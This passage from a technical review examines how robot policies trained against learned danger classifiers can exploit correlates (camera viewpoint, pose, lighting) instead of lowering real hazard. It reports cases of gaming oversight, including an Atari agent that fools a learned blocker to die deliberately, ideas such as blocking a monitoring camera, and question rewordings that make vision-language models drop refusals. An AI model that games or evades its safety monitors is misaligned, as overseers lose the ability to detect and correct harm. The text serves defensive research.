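| The room happens to be dark | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| The room happens to be bright | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| The robot lights the room at all times | 6.6% | 15.5% |
| The robot lights the room on the evening shift | 6.6% | 40% |

Causal theory writes $\mathrm{do}(Z=z)$ when someone sets a variable $Z$ by hand instead of observing it. With $H$ for the hazard, $Z$ for the light level and $s$ for the shift,

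$$P(H\mid Z=z)=\sum_s P(s\mid z)\,P(H\mid s), \qquad P(H\mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(H\mid s)=P(H).$$

A bright room is evidence that it is daytime, unless the robot lit it. Turning on the lamp therefore leaves the hazard at its base rate for that shift. If better light also helped people keep their hands clear, the causal graph would have an arrow from darkness to hazard, and the lamp would reduce the hazard somewhat.

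Selecting bright moments is different from creating them. A robot that worked only when the room happened to be bright would face a hazard of 6.6%, as predicted. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore do not count it as causal Goodhart when someone overlooks a shared cause but only selects on the measure. They add that the measure stops being useful if the shared cause stops varying. A robot that works only in the evening gains nothing from waiting for bright moments, because the evening hazard is 40% whether or not the room is bright.

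In the camera example the hazard causes the correlate, since a nearby hand looks large, but the conclusion is the same. Manheim and Garrabrant call this case metric manipulation and illustrate it with a teacher who changes students' grades. The new grades give no information about learning, however the two were related before. When an agent manipulates the metric in response to an incentive, they classify it as a "cobra effect", after the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. They write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's measure. Constrained training builds an objective of this form, with task reward as the old goal and $-\lambda\hat{c}$ as the added measure.

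*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies learned reward models for text, treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart rather than a separate category. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. In the paper's experiments, this would look much like ordinary selection for noise. A plot of predicted against true cost therefore cannot identify the mechanism. Identifying it requires restoring the correlate and measuring again.

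*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) does not use a causal graph. It proves that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. In the weak form of the law, over-optimising is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it is harmful. The causal graph implies that lighting the room does not reduce the hazard, but it does not show whether the hazard will rise. In the camera example, the hazard rose because satisfying the constraint left the policy free to pursue reward close to the hand.

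### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their features to get a better decision from a classifier, such as applicants for a loan. Much of this field assumed that the true label stays fixed when the features move. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop that assumption, as does the later *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023). Their person has features $x$, knows the classifier $f$ and chooses the change

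$$a^*\in\arg\max_a\; f(x+a)-c(a;x),$$

where $c$ is the cost of making the change. The classifier encourages improvement if these responses raise the average true label $Y$, and gaming if they do not:

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y\text{ after the response}]-\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

In the paper's running example, a software company scores applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the company gets better engineers. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing teaches them nothing, applicants have longer CVs but are no more skilled. The same records of skill and contributions could arise in either case.

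Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure for finding classifiers that encourage improvement could also find the direction of every causal link in a graph, which observational data cannot do in general. Suppose the procedure always finds such a classifier when one exists and reports failure otherwise. Take two variables with a direct causal link of unknown direction, use the second as the label, and let people change only the first. If the first causes the second, some classifier will encourage improvement and the procedure will find it. If the second causes the first, changing the first cannot improve the second, so the procedure will report failure. Running the procedure once per link therefore gives every direction. The proof assumes that for every causal link, some change to the cause raises the effect on average.

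Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as this kind of causal inference. Miller and colleagues caution that their results are "not hardness results per se", because causal modelling faces only the usual limits of observational data. An engineer who wants lower predicted danger to mean lower danger faces the same problem, but can experiment more easily than a bank, which can hardly assign incomes to its applicants at random. The engineer can turn the camera, move the lamp and check whether the hand is still in reach.

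A classifier can be safe without using any cause of the label. In an example from Miller and colleagues, $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $Z$, and the classifier uses only $Z$, which has no effect on the label $Y$. The cost of changes is $\tfrac12 a^\top C a$, where $C$ has determinant 1, and the best response raises $X$, and with it the label, by $-C_{12}$. If $C_{12}=0$, people change only $Z$ and the label doesn't improve. If $C_{12}=-0.5$, changing $X$ and $Z$ together has a lower cost than changing $Z$ alone, so the label improves by 0.5 even though the classifier doesn't use $X$. Similarly, if the robot's camera always faces the hand, the easiest way to make the hand look small is to back away from it.

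### Whether a policy behaves like a strategic person

Formally, the match is close. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda>0$, subtracting the reward $r_0$ of the original behaviour and dividing by $\lambda$ does not alter which behaviour scores best:

$$\arg\max_a\,\big(r_a-\lambda\hat{c}_a\big)=\arg\max_a\,\Big(-\hat{c}_a-\frac{r_0-r_a}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The policy therefore corresponds to a strategic person who wants a low danger score. A change improves the policy's objective only if it lowers the score by more than $(r_0-r_a)/\lambda$, the lost reward divided by the multiplier. For a manipulation that loses 0.1 of reward, this threshold is 0.1 when the multiplier is 1 and 0.02 when it is 5. The threshold for a real risk reduction falls in the same proportion.

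A policy can change the correlate instead of the hazard without any private interest or intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of evaluation measures must under-invest in the qualities those measures omit. The vocabulary paper treats the resulting gap as a property of the measure, not of the optimiser's intentions.

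Unlike a strategic person, who knows the classifier and works out a response, a policy has to find one by trial and error. The theorem by Miller and colleagues allows for some imperfection, because it requires only an approximate best response, one that achieves a fixed share of the best possible payoff. A policy that never turns its wrist during training may not achieve even that share. Applicants also respond after the bank has published its rule, whereas a policy usually adapts during training, when engineers can still watch it.

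Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. They distinguish causal features, which affect the outcome, from spurious ones, which share an unobserved cause with the outcome. In their loan example, income affects repayment, while education may only reflect social background. They assume that the unobserved cause can change the outcome only within a limited range of the causal features, and that a large enough improvement in those features takes anyone out of that range. They also assume that improving the causal features never makes the outcome worse, and that the difficulty of a change depends on its distance. Under these assumptions, if people's incentive to adapt exceeds a certain threshold, some classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors after they adapt.

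The classifier achieves this by being too demanding. It approves only people beyond the ambiguous range, and those with enough incentive move there. For a robot, the equivalent classifier would call a distance safe only if even the fastest person could not reach the tool from there. A high multiplier would then help by pushing the arm past the ambiguous distances. If the classifier uses spurious features, the same incentive can lead to gaming.

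The theorem depends on knowing which features are causal, and Góis and colleagues test their theory on synthetic data. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that sorting features this way takes domain knowledge that is often unavailable. In camera images, the pixels that show a hand near a blade and the hand's apparent size are both effects of the hazard, so an image classifier limited to causes of the label would have nothing to use. For danger classifiers, it is more useful to distinguish features by whether the robot can change them without changing the hazard.

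### Control incentives, and which correlates a robot can move

A causal influence diagram represents this distinction as a graph. It contains the agent's decision, the variables in its environment and its utility, the quantity it maximises, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. For a variable $X$ and a decision $d$, let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took the value that $d$ would give it while everything else stayed as it was. An incentive to control $X$ exists if, in some situation, this differs on average from the ordinary utility under every optimal policy:

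$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \text{observations}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}\mid \text{observations}].$$

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

$$\text{decision}\;\dashrightarrow\;X\;\dashrightarrow\;\text{utility}.$$

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. Posts influence the user's later opinions, which influence clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the choice of posts cannot affect them. In the paper's terms, the original opinions have value of control, meaning the system would benefit if it could set them, but no control incentive.

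In constrained training, the utility is reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost, so any feature that affects the classifier's output also affects the utility. Whether the policy's actions can change that feature depends on the robot and its workspace.

| Correlate | Route from the robot's action | Control incentive possible |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint of a wrist camera | Turning the wrist | Yes |
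| The arm's own pose | Moving any joint | Yes |
| Lighting on the work | Carrying the work to a lamp, or casting a shadow | Sometimes |
| View from a camera bolted to the bench | Blocking the lens | Sometimes |
| Time of day | None | No |
| Colour of the walls | None | No |

The robot cannot change the time of day, but it may be able to postpone a job, which makes the job's start time a feature it can manipulate. If the evening shift really is more dangerous, postponing work until morning reduces the hazard as well as the predicted danger.

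A policy can also exploit a correlate that it cannot change. Suppose the classifier understates the danger of close work by day and overstates it in the evening. A policy that can tell the time will do its close work by day, when the same hazard uses less of the budget. This does not meet the definition of correlate manipulation, because the policy leaves the correlate unchanged, but it also lets the hazard exceed the budget. Everitt and colleagues use a separate term, response incentive, for a variable that every optimal policy reacts to. Mounting a camera where the robot cannot reach it removes the control incentive but may leave a response incentive.

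The path condition has several limits. The hazard also satisfies it, because backing away from the hand lowers the predicted cost too, so an engineer checking for possible manipulation has to look for a path from action to correlate to prediction that bypasses the hazard. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results require a known causal graph and do not give the relative strength of incentives. The results also cover only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. A diagram may also allow an incentive that the actual system lacks. For example, if the classifier's weight on pose happens to be zero, the arrow from pose to prediction has no effect.

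*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same method to an agent that changes what its reward function observes. The agent's action affects the relationship between the world and the observation, which affects the observation and, through it, the reward. Some variation in that relationship is legitimate, as when an agent turns its head, so the paper counts only changes beyond an intended range as tampering. It also notes that the incentive to tamper is weaker when the agent and the reward function share an observation, because corrupting it deprives the agent of information it may need for the task, whereas the agent loses nothing if their observations are separate. The same applies to danger classifiers. A robot arm that steers by its wrist camera works partly blind when it turns that camera away, but if it can block a separate monitoring camera,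 it can do so without losing any information it uses.

Researchers now draw the same kind of graph for learned reward models in language. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) traces reward hacking to a path from features such as an answer's length or style to its predicted reward.

### Policy confounding

The correlations so far came from the workshop (the shift, the lamps, how a hand looks on camera), but an agent's own habits can also create them. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In its Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. Once the agent has learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, its location reveals the colour, and it no longer needs to remember the signal. Suau and colleagues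 then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents that had relied on location could no longer choose the right goal.

They define the problem with the do-operator. A policy confounds a compressed description of the state if that description predicts rewards or next states differently when the agent arrives there by habit and when someone sets it by hand. For a danger classifier that relies on a correlate $Z$, the corresponding condition is

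$$P^{\pi}(H\mid Z=z)\neq P(H\mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z)),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that collected the training data.

The correlation strengthens as the policy improves. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures for a corridor where an agent must collect a key before it opens a door. The table shows how often the agent has the key when it reaches cell 6, near the door.

| Probability of the best action | Has the key at location 6 |
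|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% |
| 0.6 | 93.1% |
| 0.7 | 98.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% |

A classifier that inferred the key from the location would be 99.9% accurate on the last policy's data. It would be wrong every time if the agent started at location 6 without the key, which is how Suau tests his agents.

A robot's caution could produce the same effect. Suppose engineers record a careful policy that slows the robot's arm whenever a hand comes near. Slow movement then accompanies the hazard in the recordings, so a classifier may learn that a slow arm means danger. A second policy, trained to keep predicted danger low, can then do so by recklessly moving the arm fast near the hand. The brake light in De Haan and colleagues' example is similar, except that it reflected a human driver's habit.

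The experiments in *Bad Habits* suggest that varied data helps. PPO, which learns only from the current policy's runs, first improved on the altered mazes and then got worse as the agent settled into a route. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, performed well on them when the store held 100,000 steps, but its performance in the Frozen T-Maze fell when the store held only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in that maze but was not enough in the key task. This implies that engineers building a danger classifier should keep recordings from many policies, including clumsy ones, although random actions are themselves hazardous near people.

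Suau's later paper finds that the training signal also matters. Many methods multiply each update by the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the average for that state. If the description contains only the location, the advantage of moving right with the key at location 6 falls from 0.305 under the random policy to 0.006 under the best policy in the table. Without the key, it falls from −0.695 to −0.994. Rare cases therefore keep their influence as they become rarer. Agents trained this way coped with the altered tasks, but failed in the key task when the software rescaled the advantages within each batch, as most versions of PPO do. Training a classifier on labelled recordings does not include this correction unless engineers add it.

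All of these experiments use small grid worlds that Suau and colleagues designed to expose the problem. The experiments examine what an agent's own network ignores, and they always use the true reward. Applying the results to a separate danger classifier is an inference based on the mathematics, which is the same in both cases.

### What only experiments can settle

None of these theorems shows which features a trained network uses. The path condition requires an arrow from the correlate to the predicted cost, and only tests on actual classifiers can measure how often that arrow exists for viewpoint, pose or lighting and how much it matters.

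It is also uncertain whether training will find the manipulation, because control incentives describe optimal policies, which training may not reach. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes these incentives from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. A robot may turn its camera for an unrelated reason and still lower the predicted danger.

Whether a learner manipulates its own future inputs can depend on how it is trained. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results this way, as when a recommender system drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Adding meta-learning, an outer loop that tunes the learner itself, could bring out this behaviour. Q-learning, the family of methods that includes DQN, also showed it in some tests. The experiments used toy problems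 with ordinary performance measures and no danger classifier.

Policies probably also learn to manipulate a correlate more easily when they can change it gradually. Turning a wrist by two degrees lowers the predicted danger slightly, so trial and error can reinforce the movement step by step. A light switch across the room has no effect on the prediction until the robot presses it, and a policy may never do so during training. If this is right, experiments should find manipulation of viewpoint and pose more often than manipulation of lighting, even when the classifier relies on all three equally.

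## Tests of what danger classifiers read

A policy can exploit a correlate only if the classifier's output depends on it. Researchers can check this without training a policy, by measuring how much information about danger the classifier's inputs contain, examining its errors, or changing one feature of a scene to see whether its output changes. Kim and colleagues, whose simulated hot plate appeared earlier, studied inputs in which the hazard is partly invisible.

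### Hot wax and a colour camera

In Kim and colleagues' main robot experiment, an arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax below 72°C. An infrared camera on the wrist measures the temperature. A colour camera shows only whether the wax has melted, which often accompanies overheating. The researchers recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down, and they used the infrared images to label frames as unsafe. They then trained one world model on colour images alone and another on both colour and infrared images, and built a danger classifier and a safety filter on each. Both classifiers used the same labels, so the colour-only classifier lacked only the information needed to predict them.

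The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the world model's compressed version of an image to measure how much the image reveals about the label. They did the same for a second task, in which a robot tilts a bottle that may contain rice.

| Task and input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
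| Wax, both | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.853 |
| Rice, colour | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Rice, touch | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.221 |
| Rice, both | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.968 |

For wax in colour, the probe's accuracy was 0.870, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.626. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe frames and the share of unsafe frames that the probe gets right, so a probe that always answers "safe" scores 0.5. Together, the two published figures imply that the probe recognised between 25% and 38% of the overheated frames, provided those frames were the minority. If a tenth of the frames were unsafe, which is about the proportion in another of the study's tests, the probe would recognise 32% of the overheated frames and 93% of the safe ones. Always answering "safe" would then be 90% accurate, which is better than the probe.

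Mutual information measures how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about it before seeing the image, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference by $H(Y)$ gives a number between 0, when the image provides no information about the label, and 1, when it determines the label completely. If a tenth of the frames are unsafe, the label has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The colour image removes about 0.10 bits and the infrared image about 0.38. Rare hazards inflate accuracy because a classifier can easily label the many safe frames correctly, but they don't inflate normalised information in the same way, since a constant guess removes no uncertainty.

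The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate for images, so Kim and colleagues use the probe's average log loss in its place:

$$I(Y;X)\;\ge\;H(Y)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q(Y\mid X)\big],$$

where $Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The result is a lower bound, and a more flexible probe might extract more from the same colour images. The wax test set was also small, at a tenth of 40 runs. Four runs are enough to show a gap as wide as that between 0.221 and 0.801, but not to trust the third decimal place.

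A high score on this measure doesn't rule out a shortcut. In the wrist-camera example, the person's apparent size has a normalised information of 0.68 and the distance sensor only 0.50. Apparent size scores higher because the measure depends on the recordings, where it predicts the hazard better. An engineer who chose inputs by mutual information would keep apparent size, even though the arm can manipulate it.

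### The filter on the hotplate

Kim and colleagues then ran the filters on the robot. The task policy held the pan on the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter lifted the pan. The filter with both cameras lifted it in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

Acting too late does not fully explain this. The colour-only filter took over at widely varying temperatures, but the average was below the wax's failure temperature. Its fallback policy then usually left the pan where it was. The policy learned inside a world model whose false predictions of overheating may have given it little reason to lift the pan. Given three frames and a planned series of actions, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of all test sequences, including one in which the arm was lifting the pan off the heat. The model with both cameras made this error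 in 0.4% of sequences.

These trials show the effect of missing information, not deliberate use of a cue, because the arm did nothing to make hot wax look solid. The experiment also doesn't establish that the colour-only classifier relied on melting, although that is plausible. Testing this would require a comparison, such as melted wax at a safe temperature against equally melted wax above 72°C.

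The simulated vehicle that stayed on its hot plate comes closer to correlate manipulation, because its policy avoided the visible sign of overheating but not the overheating itself. In this case, the normalised information was 0.182 for colour and 0.909 for infrared. Kim and colleagues illustrate this behaviour but give no failure rate.

### Spills that the camera cannot predict

The rice task separates recognising danger from predicting it. A spill counts as a failure once more than five grains are visible outside the bottle. A colour image is almost enough to determine whether rice has already spilled, with a normalised information of 0.962, but because the bottle is opaque, the image does not show whether an upright bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger helps determine that.

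In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. The model with touch made that mistake once. Touch alone gives little information about whether a spill has already happened (0.221), so testing sensors on present danger would have understated the value of touch, which mattered most for prediction.

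The two models again had similar overall accuracy. Across all recorded test sequences, the colour-only model predicted the outcome correctly in 98.2% of cases and the model with touch in 98.5%. But where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times out of four. For a danger classifier, such disagreements are worth checking first, because optimisation may push a policy towards the cases that the weaker model gets wrong.

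### Infrared supervision and conformal calibration

Kim and colleagues tried a different repair for each task. For the wax, they trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well, so the working robot did not need an infrared camera. With this filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The extra training could not add temperature to a colour image, and the normalised information stayed low, at 0.15. The training did improve the model's predictions of what actions do, such as that lifting a pan cools it, but the filter's interventions were still poorly timed. On a brightness scale where 0.75 marks failure, the filter with an infrared camera stepped in at 0.695 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.073. The filter with infrared supervision alone stepped in at 0.522 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.208, so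 it often interrupted the job long before it needed to. The study reports the best saved version of each filter, which may overstate the performance of all of them.

For the rice, they kept the model and changed the threshold at which the filter blocks an action. They set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses past errors. For each of 50 runs that ended in a spill, they noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted for the action sequence that caused it. They then chose a threshold that would have missed about 12% of these spills, which was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

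| Model | Full bottle: robot poured | Empty bottle: robot poured |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% of 50 trials | 18% of 50 trials |
| Colour and touch | 14% of 50 trials | 60% of 50 trials |

Both filters came close to the 12% target. The colour-only filter did so by blocking nearly everything, and it treated full and empty bottles almost alike. Calibration made this classifier safer, but the filter also stopped the robot from tilting empty bottles in 82% of trials.

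The guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which roughly means that both come from the same process. Kim and colleagues kept the task policy fixed, so the assumption was reasonable. If the policy continued learning while the filter blocked its actions, it could come to prefer pours that the model rates below 0.02, and the 12% figure would no longer hold.

### The stacked book and the white background

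A classifier can also have all the relevant information and still point engineers to the wrong cause. *CUPID* (2025), a study of how to choose training data for robots, includes an experiment in which an arm pulls a target book from a shelf. If the book stands alone, the arm can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the arm has to pull vertically, or the upper book falls. The arm learned by imitation from 120 demonstrations:

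| Background | Book on top? | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | Horizontal | 60 |
| White | Yes | Vertical | 20 |
| Dark | Yes | Vertical | 40 |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull. In tests, the background was always white, and the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials.

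Demo-SCORE, an existing method for cleaning up such data, trains a classifier to separate states in successful runs from states in failed ones, then discards demonstrations that resemble failure. According to *CUPID*, this classifier "appears to" attribute failure to the stacked book instead of the white background that made the policy choose the wrong pull. Every test run had a white background, so the classifier could not use the background to tell failures from successes, but it could use the book. More runs of the same kind would have strengthened the association between the book and failure.

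Removing the demonstrations this classifier flags makes the original problem worse. It marks demonstrations with a stacked book as bad, including the 20 that show the correct pull against a white background. If all 20 were removed, every remaining demonstration with a white background would show a horizontal pull. *CUPID* instead proposes estimating how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's successes and failures. This method removed mainly horizontal pulls with a white background, and the retrained policy succeeded in 84% of trials.

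Demo-SCORE uses its classifier to select data, not as a danger classifier in a constraint, and no policy was trained to lower its output. The stacked book is also more than a correlate, because without it no book can fall. The classifier's output is a reasonable warning that something might go wrong, but a misleading guide to what the robot should change. A policy trained to lower that output could do so by avoiding shelves with stacked books, and never learn the vertical pull. An engineer can guard against this by including both failed and successful runs with each background.

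### CLIP as a danger score

Some danger scores require no labelled failures. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used the image-text model CLIP to score danger in simulated car racing. The score at each step was the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the camera image and four descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier. The true cost was 1 for each step in contact with an obstacle, with a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

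The score barely changes as the danger increases. In three example frames, it was 0.619 on an empty track, 0.622 with cones and tyres at the sides, and 0.634 with a barrel straight ahead. The order is right, but the range is only 0.015. Over a larger sample, the rank correlation between the score and collision frequency was 0.19, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means none. The sample was large enough that chance is a very unlikely explanation, but a correlation this weak is little help in picking out dangerous moments.

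The study's better figures for discrimination belong to a different quantity, a confidence weight that determines how much CLIP's output counts in each frame. Let $m$ be the frame's similarity to descriptions of safe driving minus its similarity to descriptions of danger. The weight is

$$\kappa=\big|\,2\sigma\big(s(m-c)\big)-1\,\big|,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $c$ is a centre and $s$ sets the steepness. The weight is close to 0 when $m$ is near the centre and close to 1 when $m$ is far from it in either direction. It therefore measures how decisive the comparison is, and a very safe frame can have a high weight too.

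Tetteh and Fleming tested the weight on 50,000 frames using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random frame with contact gets a higher weight than a random frame without. Guessing gives 0.5. With $c$ and $s$ calibrated on frames from random driving, the AUC was 0.82 on the middle track and 0.78 on the hardest. With the default settings it was 0.13 and 0.34. An AUC of 0.13 means that frames with contact usually got lower weights than frames without, although Tetteh and Fleming describe the default figures as near chance. The formula may explain this reversal, because with the centre at 0, frames that closely match safe driving get the highest weights. CLIP's output therefore contains information about contact, and calibration seems to have helped largely by correcting the direction.

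Even an AUC of 0.78 leaves many errors when only about 1% of frames involve contact. The test also measures whether the weight detects contact already under way, while the score is meant to warn beforehand. Tetteh and Fleming illustrate such a warning with a single run, in which the danger score rises several steps before the collision.

The median of $m$ rose from 0.011 on the empty track to 0.018 and then 0.025 as the tracks got harder. By the definition of $m$, a track full of barrels matched the descriptions of safe driving, relative to the descriptions of danger, better than an empty track did. CLIP may respond partly to a correlate, the number of racing objects in view, but the study did not test this.

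An ablation, which changes one part of a system at a time, tested where the danger score should enter training. With a standard constrained method on the hardest track, adding the score to the simulator's cost led to catastrophic episodes, with more than four times the permitted cost, in 20% of tests, compared with 13% without CLIP. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so the difference is about four episodes in 60.

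Tetteh and Fleming attribute the worse result to noise in the score, but the score's scale could also explain it. If they used their usual weight of 0.5, a score of about 0.6 at every step would add roughly 300 to the cost of a full episode, and no policy could have met the budget of 25. The ablation is therefore a warning about using raw similarity as a cost, but it does not show that the policy manipulated a cue.

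In medium traffic in a driving simulator, a version that used the confidence weight had catastrophic episodes in 26% of 100 tests, compared with 41% for the baseline. It showed no clear benefit in light or heavy traffic. Unlike the baseline, this version also rewarded the car for frames that matched safe driving, so the improvement can't be attributed to the danger score alone. On the hardest racing track, where the study isolated the score's effect on the multiplier, average cost fell only from 40.7 to 40.2.

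Across five heavy-traffic training runs, the average score stayed between 0.602 and 0.604, while the share of catastrophic test episodes ranged from 0% to 55%. Tetteh and Fleming take the steady score as evidence that CLIP did not cause the differences between runs. It also means that an engineer could not have used the average score to tell the safest policy from the most dangerous one.

### Changing one cue at a time

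A counterfactual test is the most direct way to find out what a classifier relies on. It changes one feature, keeps the hazard the same and checks whether the output changes. Such tests are easy to run on language. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images and had been fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. In the fine-tuning data, the way a question opened was strongly correlated with its safety label. When harmful questions were reworded to open like typical harmless ones, the models often answered questions they had previously refused. Other rewordings had little effect, so the change in the opening mattered, not rewording in general. Giving harmless questions the openings typical of harmful ones made the models refuse them. These models were generating answers rather than scoring danger for a robot, but their safety decisions changed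 with a correlate while the content stayed the same.

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial test for proximity. The researchers built safety filters on several vision models and tried them on a simulated car with a front-facing camera. They covered one patch of the image at a time with a black or white square and recorded how much the filter's estimate of safety changed. With an obstacle directly ahead, only the filters built on DINO-CLS and VC1 depended mainly on that obstacle. The VC1 filter depended more on the obstacle's top than on its front, although the front matters more for a collision. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that DINO-CLS does better because its training images included some from depth-estimation datasets, but they did not test this.

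Covering patches of an image shows which part matters, but not which property of that part. A filter that depends on the obstacle could be using its distance or just how much of the image it fills. A counterfactual test would compare a small obstacle close to the car with a large one further away, chosen so that both fill the same area of the image. If the danger estimates were equal, the filter would be using apparent size.

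The evidence on lighting is weaker. Tetteh and Fleming list unusual lighting, along with motion blur and shadows, among the conditions in which CLIP matches descriptions of safety and danger about equally well. The confidence weight then falls, so the danger score has little influence. They give no separate error rate for lighting, but one could measure it in a simulator by rendering each scene at several light levels without moving any objects.

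The closest result on pose concerns camera direction. When the racing car drives very close alongside a barrier, the camera gets a sideways view unlike the images CLIP handles well, and the confidence weight falls to about 0.3. Tetteh and Fleming note that the car then has no early warning just when it is closest to the barrier. In the wrist-camera example, the hazard is also close while the camera faces elsewhere. However, the racing system gives less weight to a doubtful score, whereas the example's classifier gives a low score with high confidence.

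Tabbara and colleagues also trained filters for a simulated humanoid that puts an apple in a bowl without letting its hand touch the bowl. The robot's observations include the positions and velocities of 25 joints, and all 3,000 training runs came from one trained policy. Under these conditions, a filter can learn to predict contact from a pose that accompanies contact only because of how that policy moves the robot, a problem called policy confounding. In their tests, they covered parts of images but did not vary the joints independently of the hazard.

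### From a fixed classifier to a trained policy

A classifier's test results can be a poor guide to how a system built on it behaves. In the humanoid task, where the filters learned from a classifier's output, Tabbara and colleagues compared each vision model's failure classifier with the filter built on the same model. The table gives results for the versions they fine-tuned on the task.

| Vision model | Classifier's correlation with true failures | Contact violations per run with the filter |
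|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.620 | 5.30 |
| DINO-CLS | 0.449 | 0.42 |
| No filter | – | 4.98 |

The model with the better classifier produced a filter that was slightly worse than having no filter, while the safest filter came from the model with the weaker classifier. The comparison does not show that a shortcut was responsible, because a filter also has to learn which states lead to failure later, and a vision model that is good at recognising contact may be bad at that.

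Whether a policy will exploit a cue that the classifier is sensitive to depends on whether the robot can change the cue, how much reward it loses by doing so and whether training finds the behaviour. A test on recordings measures none of these. It can also miss a cue that affects the classifier's output only in combinations of features that the recordings lack, and a policy may reach those combinations during training.

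In the wrist-camera example, the arm was far more dangerous when it could turn its camera. Measuring accuracy or mutual information, or swapping apparent size, would have given the same results whether or not it could.

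## Simulated agents trained against learned signals

Finding out whether a policy will exploit a classifier's weakness requires training a policy against that classifier. In the earliest close case, Saunders and colleagues trained a danger classifier, called a blocker, to take over from a human overseer and veto dangerous actions. The agent kept learning while the blocker was in use.

### Road Runner and the top of the screen

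In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that scores points for eating seed and for knocking out the Coyote chasing it. The bird usually loses a life when the Coyote touches it. Saunders and colleagues counted every death on the first level as a catastrophe. They already knew that an agent can benefit from dying there at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level. The agent scores more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

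A person vetoed dangerous moves for about four and a half hours. A neural network trained on 20,000 labelled frames then took over the vetoing, and at first there were few deaths. After 16 million frames, the agent began moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

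| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Roughly one death every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The figure for the first blocker is an average, so the rate late in training was higher. A team that checked only early in training, when the rate was low, would have thought the blocker had nearly solved the problem.

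The agent saw small greyscale frames, not the larger colour images that the blocker used. It learned about the blocker only through the penalties and replaced actions that followed a veto. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for inputs that the blocker gets wrong. The blocker had also failed a few times earlier in training, but those failures coincided with low scores, so the agent repeated only the later failure, which came with a high score.

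Saunders and colleagues write only that the position at the top of the screen, which looks different from other positions, "presumably fooled" the network. At least three explanations fit:

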